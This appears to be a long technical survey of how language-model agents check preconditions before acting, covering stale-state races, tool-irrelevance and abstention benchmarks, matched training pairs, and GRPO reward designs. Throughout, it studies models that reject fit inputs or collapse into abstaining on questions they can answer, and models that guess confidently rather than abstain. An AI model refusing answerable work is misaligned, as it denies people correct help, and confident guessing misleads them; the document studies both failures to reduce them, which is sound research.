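Language models make the interval between checking and acting long. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks in banking, travel and office software and judged that 56 of them contained a check that a later change could invalidate. On workplace-messaging tasks, the gap between the two steps averaged 1.70 seconds. Combining the steps into one tool, so that the model didn't have to read the first result before requesting the second, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Having a model rewrite the user's request to discourage risky plans helped much less, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

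Web pages can change while an agent is deciding where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed in this way. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten agents failed on changes of this kind. Three handled layout changes correctly because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code. The other seven clicked on screen coordinates, so when an advertisement appeared over the button, they clicked the advertisement. Line numbers in a file have the same weakness as coordinates, because they can refer to something else after the target moves.

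Jiang and colleagues then modified one agent to monitor the page while it planned and to stop if anything relevant had changed. All 14 test cases could trigger the failure without the monitor, but none did in ten runs each with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The monitor left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning.

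All 14 cases contained a change that mattered, so they don't measure how often the monitor would stop an agent needlessly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger the monitor.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They tested 16 database operations, such as archiving a file only if it is unlocked and its destination is free. For each operation, they paired harmful changes with harmless ones. For example, just before the agent publishes a data snapshot, the snapshot might fail validation, which is harmful, or someone might add an audit note to its record, which is harmless. The table shows what happened when the change arrived at the worst possible moment. The figures for harmful changes are calculated from the published rates.

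| Method | Harmful changes that led to a bad write | Harmless changes that blocked a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 100% | 0% |
| Recheck the conditions, then write | 100% | 0% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Write only if this record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| Test the conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

Rechecking was useless here because Zheng and colleagues timed each change to fall in the gap between the recheck and the write. When changes came at random times, the gap was so short that at most 0.2% of attempts ended in a bad write, compared with up to 66% without a check. A late recheck therefore protects well against coincidental changes but poorly against an attacker who can control the timing.

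Testing the conditions as part of the write makes the operation atomic, which means that nothing else can intervene between the test and the change. In the file-moving example, the Linux command `mv -n -t archive a.txt` comes close. It fails unless "archive" is an existing folder, and it won't overwrite a file of the same name. The agent should still check afterwards that the file moved, since some versions of `mv` report success when they skip a file.

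The method at the bottom of the table works only for conditions that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use, and the method missed all five. The guard that blocked any change to the record stopped three, so its crude rule gave some protection against hazards that nobody had thought of. That protection may justify a high rate of false rejections for deletions, but probably not for actions that are easy to reverse.

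Another remedy is a lock, with which the agent reserves the file or record and makes other programs wait until it has finished. Locking protected the deletions once both the agent and the program adding the new reference had to take the same lock. Only adding a test for references failed every time the two operations overlapped. A lock doesn't help if the other program ignores it, as a website's advertising code would.

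The software should also keep its own record of what the agent saw. In one version of the test, the model had to repeat the record's version number in its request. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes that number happened to match the changed record and let a bad write through. Taking the number from the software's own log removed the problem. The models' stated confidence did not help. Its AUROC was near 0.5 for most of them, as expected when they cannot see the change.

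A timeout can also leave the agent unsure whether its last action took effect. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes actions that are harmless to repeat, like setting a value, from those that add something each time, like creating an order. Before repeating the second kind, the agent needs to confirm that the first attempt didn't take effect, for example by checking that the order doesn't already exist.

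Old observations can also remain in the agent's working text. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a system that tracks which file each observation came from and refreshes, removes or marks the observation when the file changes. The system doesn't revise the agent's summaries or plans, so a note reading "archive folder created" would remain after the folder was deleted.

### When no available tool fits

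An agent also needs a tool that can do the job. Software can easily check that a requested tool exists by looking up its name and permitted arguments in a list. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, argues that this check should come before any other. Iyer recorded 154 invented tools or arguments when agents worked with tools from several merged sources. Some came from leading models that had made no such errors with a single list.

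Deciding whether an existing tool suits the request is harder. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of how well models call tools. Its irrelevance category offers only tools that don't fit the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models averaged 80.2% in April 2026 and error rates among open models reached 37.5%.

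This category has 1,124 questions in the current version, according to EvalScope. A model that never calls a tool would score 100% on them, so the result is best read alongside the score on the benchmark's ordinary questions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that, after training on public data, made no call on 374 of 400 ordinary requests. Before that training, it had made a call on all 400. The scoring can also mistake a garbled call for a decision not to call. One model's perfect irrelevance score fell to 87.5% when its output was read more leniently.

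BFCL also has longer conversations in which a tool or a necessary detail is missing at first. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) documents that, since November 2024, these have tested whether the model succeeds once it receives the missing item. They no longer test whether it held back beforehand, so a good score on them isn't evidence that the model checks its inputs effectively.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also tests what a model does instead of calling a tool. For each of its 3,652 questions, the model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. The mismatches between questions and tools are subtler than in BFCL. For example, a model with access to a database of student records might get a question about the students' grades, which the database doesn't contain.

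*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, called a tool on 2,151 questions, although a tool call was the right reply to only 1,295 of all the questions asked. Even if the model made every justified call, at least 856 of its calls were wrong, which is 36% of the questions that needed a different reply. For Gemma 3 1B, an older and much smaller model, the same calculation gives at least 86%. Leading models may do considerably better than these small ones.

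*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) presents each of 200 requests twice, once with the necessary tools and once without them. This makes blanket caution easier to detect, because a model with a general bias against acting will decline both versions.

### Written rules and learned judgement

Rules written by people run quickly, need little compute, are easy to audit, and give the same verdict every time. But they take work to write and cover only what their writers anticipated, as the five unlisted hazards in the database test showed. Having a model translate instructions into formal rules would save effort, but Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into PDDL had the right meaning, and a wrong rule that people trust may be worse than no rule.

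A model can judge things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a folder called "old_final" is the one the user meant, but its errors are less predictable. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) had a second model review tool calls before they ran. This raised accuracy on BFCL's irrelevance questions from 84.9% to 89.6%, but the reviewer also flagged valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, even though they had not run yet. Lilienthal and Hong used GPT-4o to identify, from tool descriptions, which pairs of actions were vulnerable to a change between them. The resulting monitor found at most 25% of the vulnerable tasks.

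Training can improve the learned part of these checks. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the right kind of reply over a wrong one, and its score on BFCL's irrelevance questions rose from 36.3% to 78.1% with no loss on ordinary calls. For environment checks, the training would need pairs of matching scenes, one with the folder and one without, so that stopping is right only when the folder is missing.

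The two approaches can be combined by having the model identify the facts an action depends on and having ordinary software test them. In the file-moving example, the model has to recognise that "put these in archive" assumes that a folder called archive exists, choose the test, and decide whether to create a missing folder or ask the user. The software can run `test -d archive` and refuse the move if the test fails, regardless of the model's output. An exact test can still mislead if an attacker has created the folder or file it looks for.

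The model also has to respond sensibly to a refusal. Zheng and colleagues examined what four small models did after a guard had correctly blocked an action. The models tried the same action again 48.2% of the time when the message contained only a notice that the record had changed and a possibly outdated copy of it, but 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. A message such as "archive is not a folder" is therefore much more useful to an agent than "move failed", and takes the developer almost no effort to provide.

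## Building training examples that do not teach blanket rejection

The quickest way to get unfit training examples is to damage fit ones. A developer can blur photographs, delete numbers from questions or remove a folder that an agent needs, then label every damaged copy "unfit". If every damaged example is unfit and every intact one is fit, the model can get every label right by rejecting anything damaged. It may then learn that rule instead of learning to check whether the damage affects the task.

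Suppose a training set contains 500 intact photographs that are fit for the task and 500 damaged ones that are not. A model that rejects every damaged photograph and accepts the rest will be right on all 1,000. If the developer adds 500 photographs that are damaged but still fit, this rule will be right on only two-thirds of the set, and the model can do better only by learning which damage matters. If the developer adds only 50, the rule will still be right about 95% of the time, so the model will have much less to gain from learning the difference.

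### Making matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two nearly identical inputs with the same visible defect, of which only one lacks what the task needs.

| Task | Unfit version | Fit twin |
|---|---|---|
| Look for swelling at the macula | A shadow covers the macula | An equal shadow covers the edge of the retina |
| Work out a dog's dose from its weight | The weight is blank on the form | The age is blank on the form |
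| Find the date on which a lease ends | A stain hides the date | A stain hides the landlord's phone number |
| Find out whether a backup finished | The log breaks off before the backup's last line | The log breaks off just after it |

Another way to make a pair is to keep the input and change the question. A photograph with a shadowed macula can be unfit for assessing swelling but fit for assessing glaucoma. Because the same image appears with both labels, the model can't predict the label from the image alone, for instance by learning that shadows near the centre always mean "unfit".

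The whole procedure has five steps:

1. List the defects that occur in practice, using logs and previously rejected inputs where possible.
2. For each unfit example, make a twin with an equally visible but harmless defect.
3. Add intact examples, so that the model also practises going ahead when nothing is wrong.
4. Keep some whole kinds of defect, such as glare, out of training and use them only for testing.
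5. Train a second model with the same amount of ordinary data in place of the twins, to find out whether the twins made the difference.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the harmful shadows are usually larger than the harmless ones, the model can learn to judge by size. The developer can check for this by training a simple classifier on the size, darkness and position of each defect, without giving it the question. If the classifier predicts the labels much better than chance, the pairs are not matched closely enough. Wagner's classifier, which used only the words of the questions, exposed a similar weakness in a set of unanswerable questions.

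### Spectra with a piece missing

In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested this idea on measurements of how much light tiny silicon structures transmit at each wavelength. A typical question was where transmission was lowest between 450 and 685 nanometres. The possible answers were several narrower ranges and "cannot be determined".

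Each spectrum came in three forms. The first was complete. The second was missing data outside the range in the question (an outside cut), so the question could still be answered. The third was missing the part of that range that contained the lowest point (an inside cut), so the question could not be answered.

The researchers measured discrimination as

D = 100 × (share of inside cuts on which the model abstains − share of outside cuts on which it abstains).

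A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always or never abstains scores 0. A model that abstains on 90% of inside cuts and 80% of outside cuts scores only 10, despite its high abstention rate. If the outside cuts are the fit inputs, D equals 100 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates described earlier, in per cent. A negative score means that the model abstains more often on harmless cuts than on harmful ones.

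Before extra training, most models rarely abstained. The table gives the discrimination of four of the models: d3-nano, an open model with 2.2 billion parameters that chooses from a list of options; Jev 1.13, a commercial model of the same type that reads only text; and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at two reasoning settings. The gold spectra come from a separate set of gold nanoparticle measurements.

| Model | Silicon, as tables | Silicon, as plots | Gold, as tables |
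|---|---|---|---|
| d3-nano | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 14 | n/a | 45 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 19 | 4 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 55 | 16 | 82 |

The low scores came from false acceptance, since these models almost never abstained on outside cuts. After an inside cut, they often chose the range containing the lowest point still visible.

The format of the data also affected whether the model abstained. In a separate test of 16 spectra whose lowest point fell in a missing middle section, Luna with low reasoning abstained on all 16 when the tables listed wavelengths in nanometres and on none when they listed photon energies. A developer should therefore make matched pairs in every format the system will receive.

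Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned d3-nano. In their original training tasks, every question about a cut spectrum was unanswerable. Tuning raised accuracy on these questions from 39% to between 88% and 100%, but several of the tuned models had learned to abstain whenever data was missing. Three lost between 54 and 70 percentage points of accuracy on outside cuts. Longer training could make this worse. In models trained only on tables in nanometres, it reduced average discrimination from 35 to 18.

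To test a remedy, the researchers added 72 spectra with matched cuts to the training set. A control set had about the same amount of extra data, all from the original tasks. On each set, they trained three models for two passes through the data and three more until accuracy on a separate development set stopped improving.

| Extra training data | Training length | Discrimination | Change in accuracy after outside cuts (points) |
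|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cuts | Two passes | 96, 94, 90 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Matched cuts | Until accuracy levelled off | 95, 90, 100 | +2, −2, 0 |
| Original tasks | Two passes | 47, −10, 12 | −27, −98, −74 |
| Original tasks | Until accuracy levelled off | −9, 53, 77 | −99, −35, 0 |

All six models trained with matched cuts avoided the shortcut, compared with one of the six controls. The published counts imply that harmless cuts made up only about 7% of the training requests. The added data also contained complete spectra and new inside cuts, so the experiment supports using the whole matched set but doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless cuts.

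The near-perfect scores may overstate what the models learned. The test spectra came from new structures, but the questions followed the training templates, and those in the silicon test covered only two ranges. Removing everything outside those ranges produces only two patterns of missing data. A model could learn to recognise both patterns as harmless without relating them to the question. Using many different ranges, or asking two questions about the same cut spectrum, would make this shortcut much harder.

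The benefit carried over only partly to plots. Although training included no images, the models with matched cuts had a discrimination of 56 to 86 on plots, compared with −6 to 50 for the controls. On tables of gold spectra, the matched cuts gave no clear advantage. Five of the six models scored between 67 and 73 and the sixth scored 97, compared with 58 to 78 for the controls. The controls lost no accuracy on harmlessly cut gold spectra, so their shortcut seems to have been tied to the silicon data. Fine-tuning also made d3-nano worse at reading complete tables of gold spectra. Its accuracy fell from 79% to between 52% and 70% in the models with matched cuts, and the controls did no better.

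### Checks that fail on a new dataset

A model trained on easy unfit examples can fail to recognize harder ones. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) examined a training method that pairs each question with a random passage and labels the pair unanswerable. T5-XL, an older language model from Google, learned to abstain on 98% of such pairs. But it abstained on only 1.1% of pairs in which the passage, written by ChatGPT, discussed the question without answering it. The model had probably learned to detect off-topic passages.

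Adding unanswerable questions from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, each written by a person to suit a particular passage, raised the figure from 1.1% to 99.9%. This shows that harder examples help, but Abdumalikov and colleagues did not measure false rejections on ChatGPT-written passages that did contain the answer.

Harder examples from a single source can also fail to transfer. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, trained probes, which in their work are small networks that modify a language model's internal activations while leaving its weights unchanged. These probes taught the model either to choose one of two answers or to abstain. The researchers used three datasets:

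- αNLI, which asks for the likelier explanation of two observations
- HellaSwag, which asks how a described situation continues
- MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on αNLI abstained on only 8% of the HellaSwag items that lacked the necessary information. The probe trained on MuSiQue abstained too often, rejecting 91% of the answerable αNLI items and 70% of the answerable HellaSwag items.

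With a 7-billion-parameter model, both failures were much smaller. The αNLI probe now abstained on 85% of the insufficient HellaSwag items, but the MuSiQue probe still rejected about 26% of the answerable items in each of the other two datasets. When Luo and colleagues trained a probe on an equal mix of αNLI and MuSiQue, without increasing the total number of examples, false rejections fell to 10% on HellaSwag and 5% on αNLI. The HellaSwag result is better evidence of transfer because the training data included αNLI but not HellaSwag. It suggests that developers should collect pairs from several sources before making many more from one.

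They also tried a method that needs very little training. It averages the model's activations over answerable examples and over unanswerable ones, and uses the difference between the averages as a fixed direction. An input's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The table compares this method with two trained checks on four question-answering datasets in which half the questions were unanswerable. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights.

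| Method | Accuracy on the dataset it came from | Average accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained probe | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Asking the untrained model whether the passage contained enough information gave 71.3%, slightly better than the trained checks did on new datasets. Asking requires no training, so it is easy to try first.

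The comparison somewhat favours the fixed direction, because the researchers reset its threshold for each new dataset to reject half the questions, the correct share. The trained checks kept the decision rule they had learned. In a related experiment with probes, resetting the threshold recovered 6 to 8 points of accuracy, so a misplaced threshold caused some of the loss, rather than a failure to separate the two kinds of question. A deployed system usually couldn't set its threshold this way, because it wouldn't know what share of its inputs is unfit.

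### How many unfit examples to include

The share of unfit examples also affects what a model learns. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studied models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns reward as the model tries problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, declined to answer only 1% of unanswerable problems.

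The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn competition problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with these. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's results for ordinary training and for the 10% mix.

| Test | No unanswerable problems in training | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems written by people: declined | 1% | 81% |
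| Unanswerable problems made by o3-mini: declined | 1% | 73% |
| Grade-school problems: correct | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500, a mixed set: correct | 70% | 70% |
| AMC 2023 competition: correct | 55% | 47% |

The competition test has only 40 problems, so the drop of 8 points amounts to about three of them.

No single share of unanswerable problems in the training data suited every model in the study. At 1%, all four models still answered most of the questions they should have declined. At 10%, a smaller model specialised in mathematics declined only about 15% of them, but at 30% it declined about 90%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of unanswerable problems whether they made up 30% or 50% of its training data, but at the 50% share its average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% after ordinary training. A developer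 can start near 10%, then raise the share only while the gain in correct rejections justifies the loss of correct answers.

The mathematics set had two weaknesses as training data for an input check. It included no edited problems that remained answerable, so a model could learn to recognise the editing rather than whether a problem can be answered. Also, when two of the researchers reviewed 300 of o3-mini's problems, only 87% were properly unanswerable. Labelling a solvable problem "unanswerable" teaches the model to reject fit inputs.

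After this training, Qwen2.5-7B also declined 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about its own uncertainty. But they didn't test any answerable factual questions, so the result doesn't rule out blanket rejection.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had much less success with a 20% share of "I don't know" answers. It studied systems that search for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the question. Another model judged whether each set of passages was sufficient to answer it. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue and, in some versions, changed the answer in 400 of them to "I don't know".

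| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" in 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" in 400 insufficient examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the sufficiency labels raised abstention from 0% to 2.2% and lowered the share of correct answers by 8.4 points. The model abstained far more often before any fine-tuning. Assigning the "I don't know" label to examples with insufficient inputs worked barely better than assigning it at random.

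Inconsistent labels may explain much of this. Joren and colleagues repeated the experiment on HotPotQA, another question set, with similar results. In the part they used for training, about 56% of the questions, or roughly 1,100 of 2,000, lacked sufficient passages. Only 400 of those were labelled "I don't know", so about 700 examples still taught the model to answer from insufficient text. They also kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which tends to favour models that seldom abstain.

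Consistent labels would also have a drawback, because the leading models in the study answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient, partly from what they already knew and partly by guessing. Before labelling such examples, a developer has to decide whether the model may use outside knowledge. That might be acceptable in a general quiz but not in a summary of a patient's records.

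### Counting the correct answers lost

Developers often add an input check to a model that people already use. Overall accuracy can then hide many of the correct answers the model loses, because newly corrected answers offset them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the answers one by one.

Zhang first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, then added abstention to copies of it in different ways. Each question offered "none of the above", which was the right choice if, for example, the picture did not match the question. The table shows the number of changes among 5,626 answerable test items, about 4,900 of which the model had originally answered correctly.

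| Method | Unanswerable items declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 54.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Fine-tuning on abstention examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Fine-tuning with a signal of how well image and text match | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Separate classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Separate classifier, 0.5% loss budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
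| Separate classifier, zero loss budget | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |

The model with the matching signal lost only 0.37 points of overall accuracy because 41 corrected answers partly offset 62 lost ones. Recently learned answers were especially likely to be lost. Plain fine-tuning on abstention examples preserved only 23 of the 57 answers that the initial training had corrected.

The separate classifier uses the model's scores for the first word of its answer. It can only keep an answer or replace it with "none of the above", so it never corrects a mistake. The loss budget is the maximum share of answerable items on which the classifier may remove a correct answer, measured on a separate set of questions. With a budget of 0.5%, the classifier declined unanswerable items at a rate 13 percentage points lower than plain fine-tuning did, but it lost 132 fewer correct answers.

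That advantage was smaller on new images. In a later test with 912 answerable items, the classifier with the 0.5% budget lost no correct answers and declined 66% of the unanswerable items. Plain fine-tuning lost four correct answers, corrected five wrong ones and declined 71% of the unanswerable items, a result many developers would prefer. The number of correct answers lost to fine-tuning evidently depends a lot on the questions, so a developer needs to count them on examples from the actual task. This is easy if the old model's correct answers are saved before training, and some of those examples can also serve as the intact inputs in the training set.

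### Matched environments for agents

The same method can produce training tasks for agents if the developer varies the environment and keeps the user's request the same. In some versions the precondition holds, in others it fails, and in others it only looks as if it fails.

In the earlier task of moving three files into a folder called "archive", suppose the agent begins by running `mkdir archive` to create the folder. If a folder of that name already exists, the command reports the error "File exists", but the agent can safely continue. If "archive" is an ordinary file, the command gives the same error, but moving a.txt to "archive" could then overwrite that file. A set of four environments covers both of these cases and two in which the command succeeds.

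| Environment | Result of `mkdir archive` | Result of `test -d archive` | Safe to move the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is called "archive" | No error | Succeeds | Yes |
| An empty folder called "archive" exists | "File exists" | Succeeds | Yes |
| An ordinary file is called "archive" | "File exists" | Fails | No |
| Another program deletes the new folder at once | No error | Fails | No |

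An agent that stops after any error and otherwise goes ahead would make the right choice in only two of the four environments. So would an agent that always stops, or one that always goes ahead. To get all four right, an agent has to run `test -d archive` or an equivalent check. In the two unsafe environments, it could then create the folder again or ask the user what to do about the file.

Labels are much easier to produce here than in medicine, because ordinary software can test the precondition exactly. The developer should still run a scripted solution in every environment labelled safe, to confirm that the task can be completed. Otherwise the training set could contain mistakes like those in the mathematics problems. Each attempt should also start from a fresh copy of the environment, since the agent's actions change it.

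Other preconditions suit the same treatment:

- **Permission.** A notice announces a code freeze until 14 July. In one environment the date is 10 July, and in its twin it is 20 July.
- **Identity.** Two customers are called J. Smith. In one environment the request includes an account number that settles which one the user means, and in its twin it includes an order number that both accounts share.
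- **Timing.** Someone edits a record just before the agent writes to it. In one environment the edit locks the record, and in its twin it adds a harmless note, much like the paired changes in the database tests by Zheng and colleagues.

A developer could train a model on folder and permission problems and hold back every identity problem for testing. The control model would train on an equal number of ordinary tasks. This comparison is especially important for agents, because the experiments with matched cuts used fixed tables and plots. An agent can gather more evidence before it decides, so training also has to teach it which check to run. The scoring must reward it for finishing the task when the check succeeds.

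## Reward design, and why training can end in rejecting everything

A model can learn from matched examples which inputs are fit, but whether it does depends heavily on how the developer scores its attempts. Some scoring rules make answering everything or rejecting everything the best policy. Under other rules the best policy is sensible, but training drifts away from it.

### How training turns scores into behaviour

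In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model attempts each question several times and a program scores every attempt, for example by comparing its numerical answer with the known answer. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. An attempt with score r gets the advantage

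A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the six wrong ones score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

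Most developers also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually measuring the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They rely on this penalty to stop training from damaging abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

The simplest score gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such grading, in both training and benchmarks, rewards confident guessing over honest abstention.

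*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in models trained on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and on none after training with right-or-wrong scores. Its right answers rose from 23% to 37%, but its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63%.

The usual remedy is a ternary reward, the scoring behind Chow's rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The best policy is then to answer only when the probability of being right is above Chow's threshold, L / (1 + L), but training doesn't always produce this policy.

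### A penalty that cancels out

Suppose a model has become cautious, and a group of eight attempts contains one answer and seven abstentions. The table shows the advantage that GRPO assigns to the answer.

| The one answer | Score | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 4 | −4 | −0.5 | 1.32 | −2.65 |
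| Wrong, L = 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, its average advantage is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = 1.06, and training pushes the model towards answering. But with L = 4, answering loses half a point on average, and Chow's rule requires an 80% chance of being right. In groups like this one, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%.

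This happens only while answers are rare, at fewer than about one per group. When groups contain many answers, the size of the penalty matters again. With L = 4, for a question with a 70% chance of a right answer, training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining if it answers the question often and towards answering if it does so rarely. Che and colleagues calculate that a model able to adjust its answer rate separately for each question would settle at a rate that depends mainly on the group size.

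Some versions of the method subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. With L = 4, the answer's advantage is then 0.875 if it is right and −3.5 if it is wrong. The average advantage is −0.44, which pushes the model towards abstaining, as the developer intended.

### How a model stops answering

Dropping the division doesn't prevent a more serious failure, in which the model stops answering questions it could easily get right. To see how this happens, let p be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, an internal number v sets this probability through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). Training moves v, and for a single question the push on it is

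p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Here m is the expected score for answering, v₀ is the original model's value of v, and β is the strength of the anchor. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the anchor, which pulls the model back towards the original.

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.008 when p is 0.008, and about 0.00002 when p is 0.00002. The reward therefore has almost no effect on a model that has almost stopped answering, since the model rarely produces an answer to score. The anchor, which developers expect to pull the model back, weakens by the same factor.

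The anchor is also too weak to rule out total abstention. If the original model answers 88% of the time, abstaining on everything gives a KL divergence of −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. Typical anchor strengths run from 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points per question. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would help in theory, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

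In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, this collapse needs all of the following conditions:

- Answering everything scores worse on average than abstaining on everything.
- The questions share a bounded readout, meaning that one internal signal with a limited range controls the decision to answer all of them.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose the penalty is 4.5, which puts Chow's threshold at about 82%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on the hard questions, which make up 80% of the total, and a 95% chance on the easy ones. Answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average and answering an easy one earns 0.73, so answering everything loses 2.36 points per question. These losses cause training to lower v. Because the questions share a readout, v falls for the easy questions too,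 and the push that would raise it again weakens as p approaches zero. A model that could set v separately for each question would end up close to Chow's rule.

This failure is hard to spot from the training curve, because the model's average score rises from −2.36 towards 0 as it stops answering, which looks like improvement. A developer can catch the problem by also taking a fixed set of questions that the original model answered correctly and tracking the share that the model still answers.

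Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using short factual questions. The model had a 15% to 35% chance of answering correctly on four-fifths of the training questions and at least a 90% chance on the rest. It had to begin each response with one symbol for answering or another for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the cancelled penalty as the cause.

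In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

As a control, they then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had worsened the results on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's push on the model was 0 and the anchor's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward's push at the same step was 108.

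A collapsed model can recover, but recovery may take far longer than most developers would train. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the average over the easy questions reached only 0.65. The smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

Some training systems discard any group in which all attempts score the same and sample another, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain only abstentions, so the system has to sample about 125 times as many groups for each update. The reward in the discarded groups would have had no effect on the model anyway, so discarding them leaves the reward's expected effect per sampled attempt unchanged.

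These experiments used one family of models and a mix of questions that the researchers chose to meet the first condition. They also required the model to decide in the first symbol of its output. Nobody has yet run equally controlled tests on a model that can reason first and refuse in its own words.

### Signs of collapse in other training runs

Other groups have seen similar behaviour without trying to produce it. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell. They report that models trained this way often end up abstaining on every question, which they call the "abstention trap".

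In their explanation, most of the early groups from which the model could learn when to abstain contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In such a group, abstaining always scores above the average. With four wrong answers at −1 and four abstentions at 0, for instance, each abstention has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. This explains why the model moves towards abstaining, and the vanishing factor p(1 − p) explains why it then has trouble moving back.

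GRPO can also turn a tiny reward for abstaining into a strong incentive to abstain. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that need several facts. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. With no reward for abstaining, the model got 49.3% right and abstained 1.7% of the time. When abstaining scored 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

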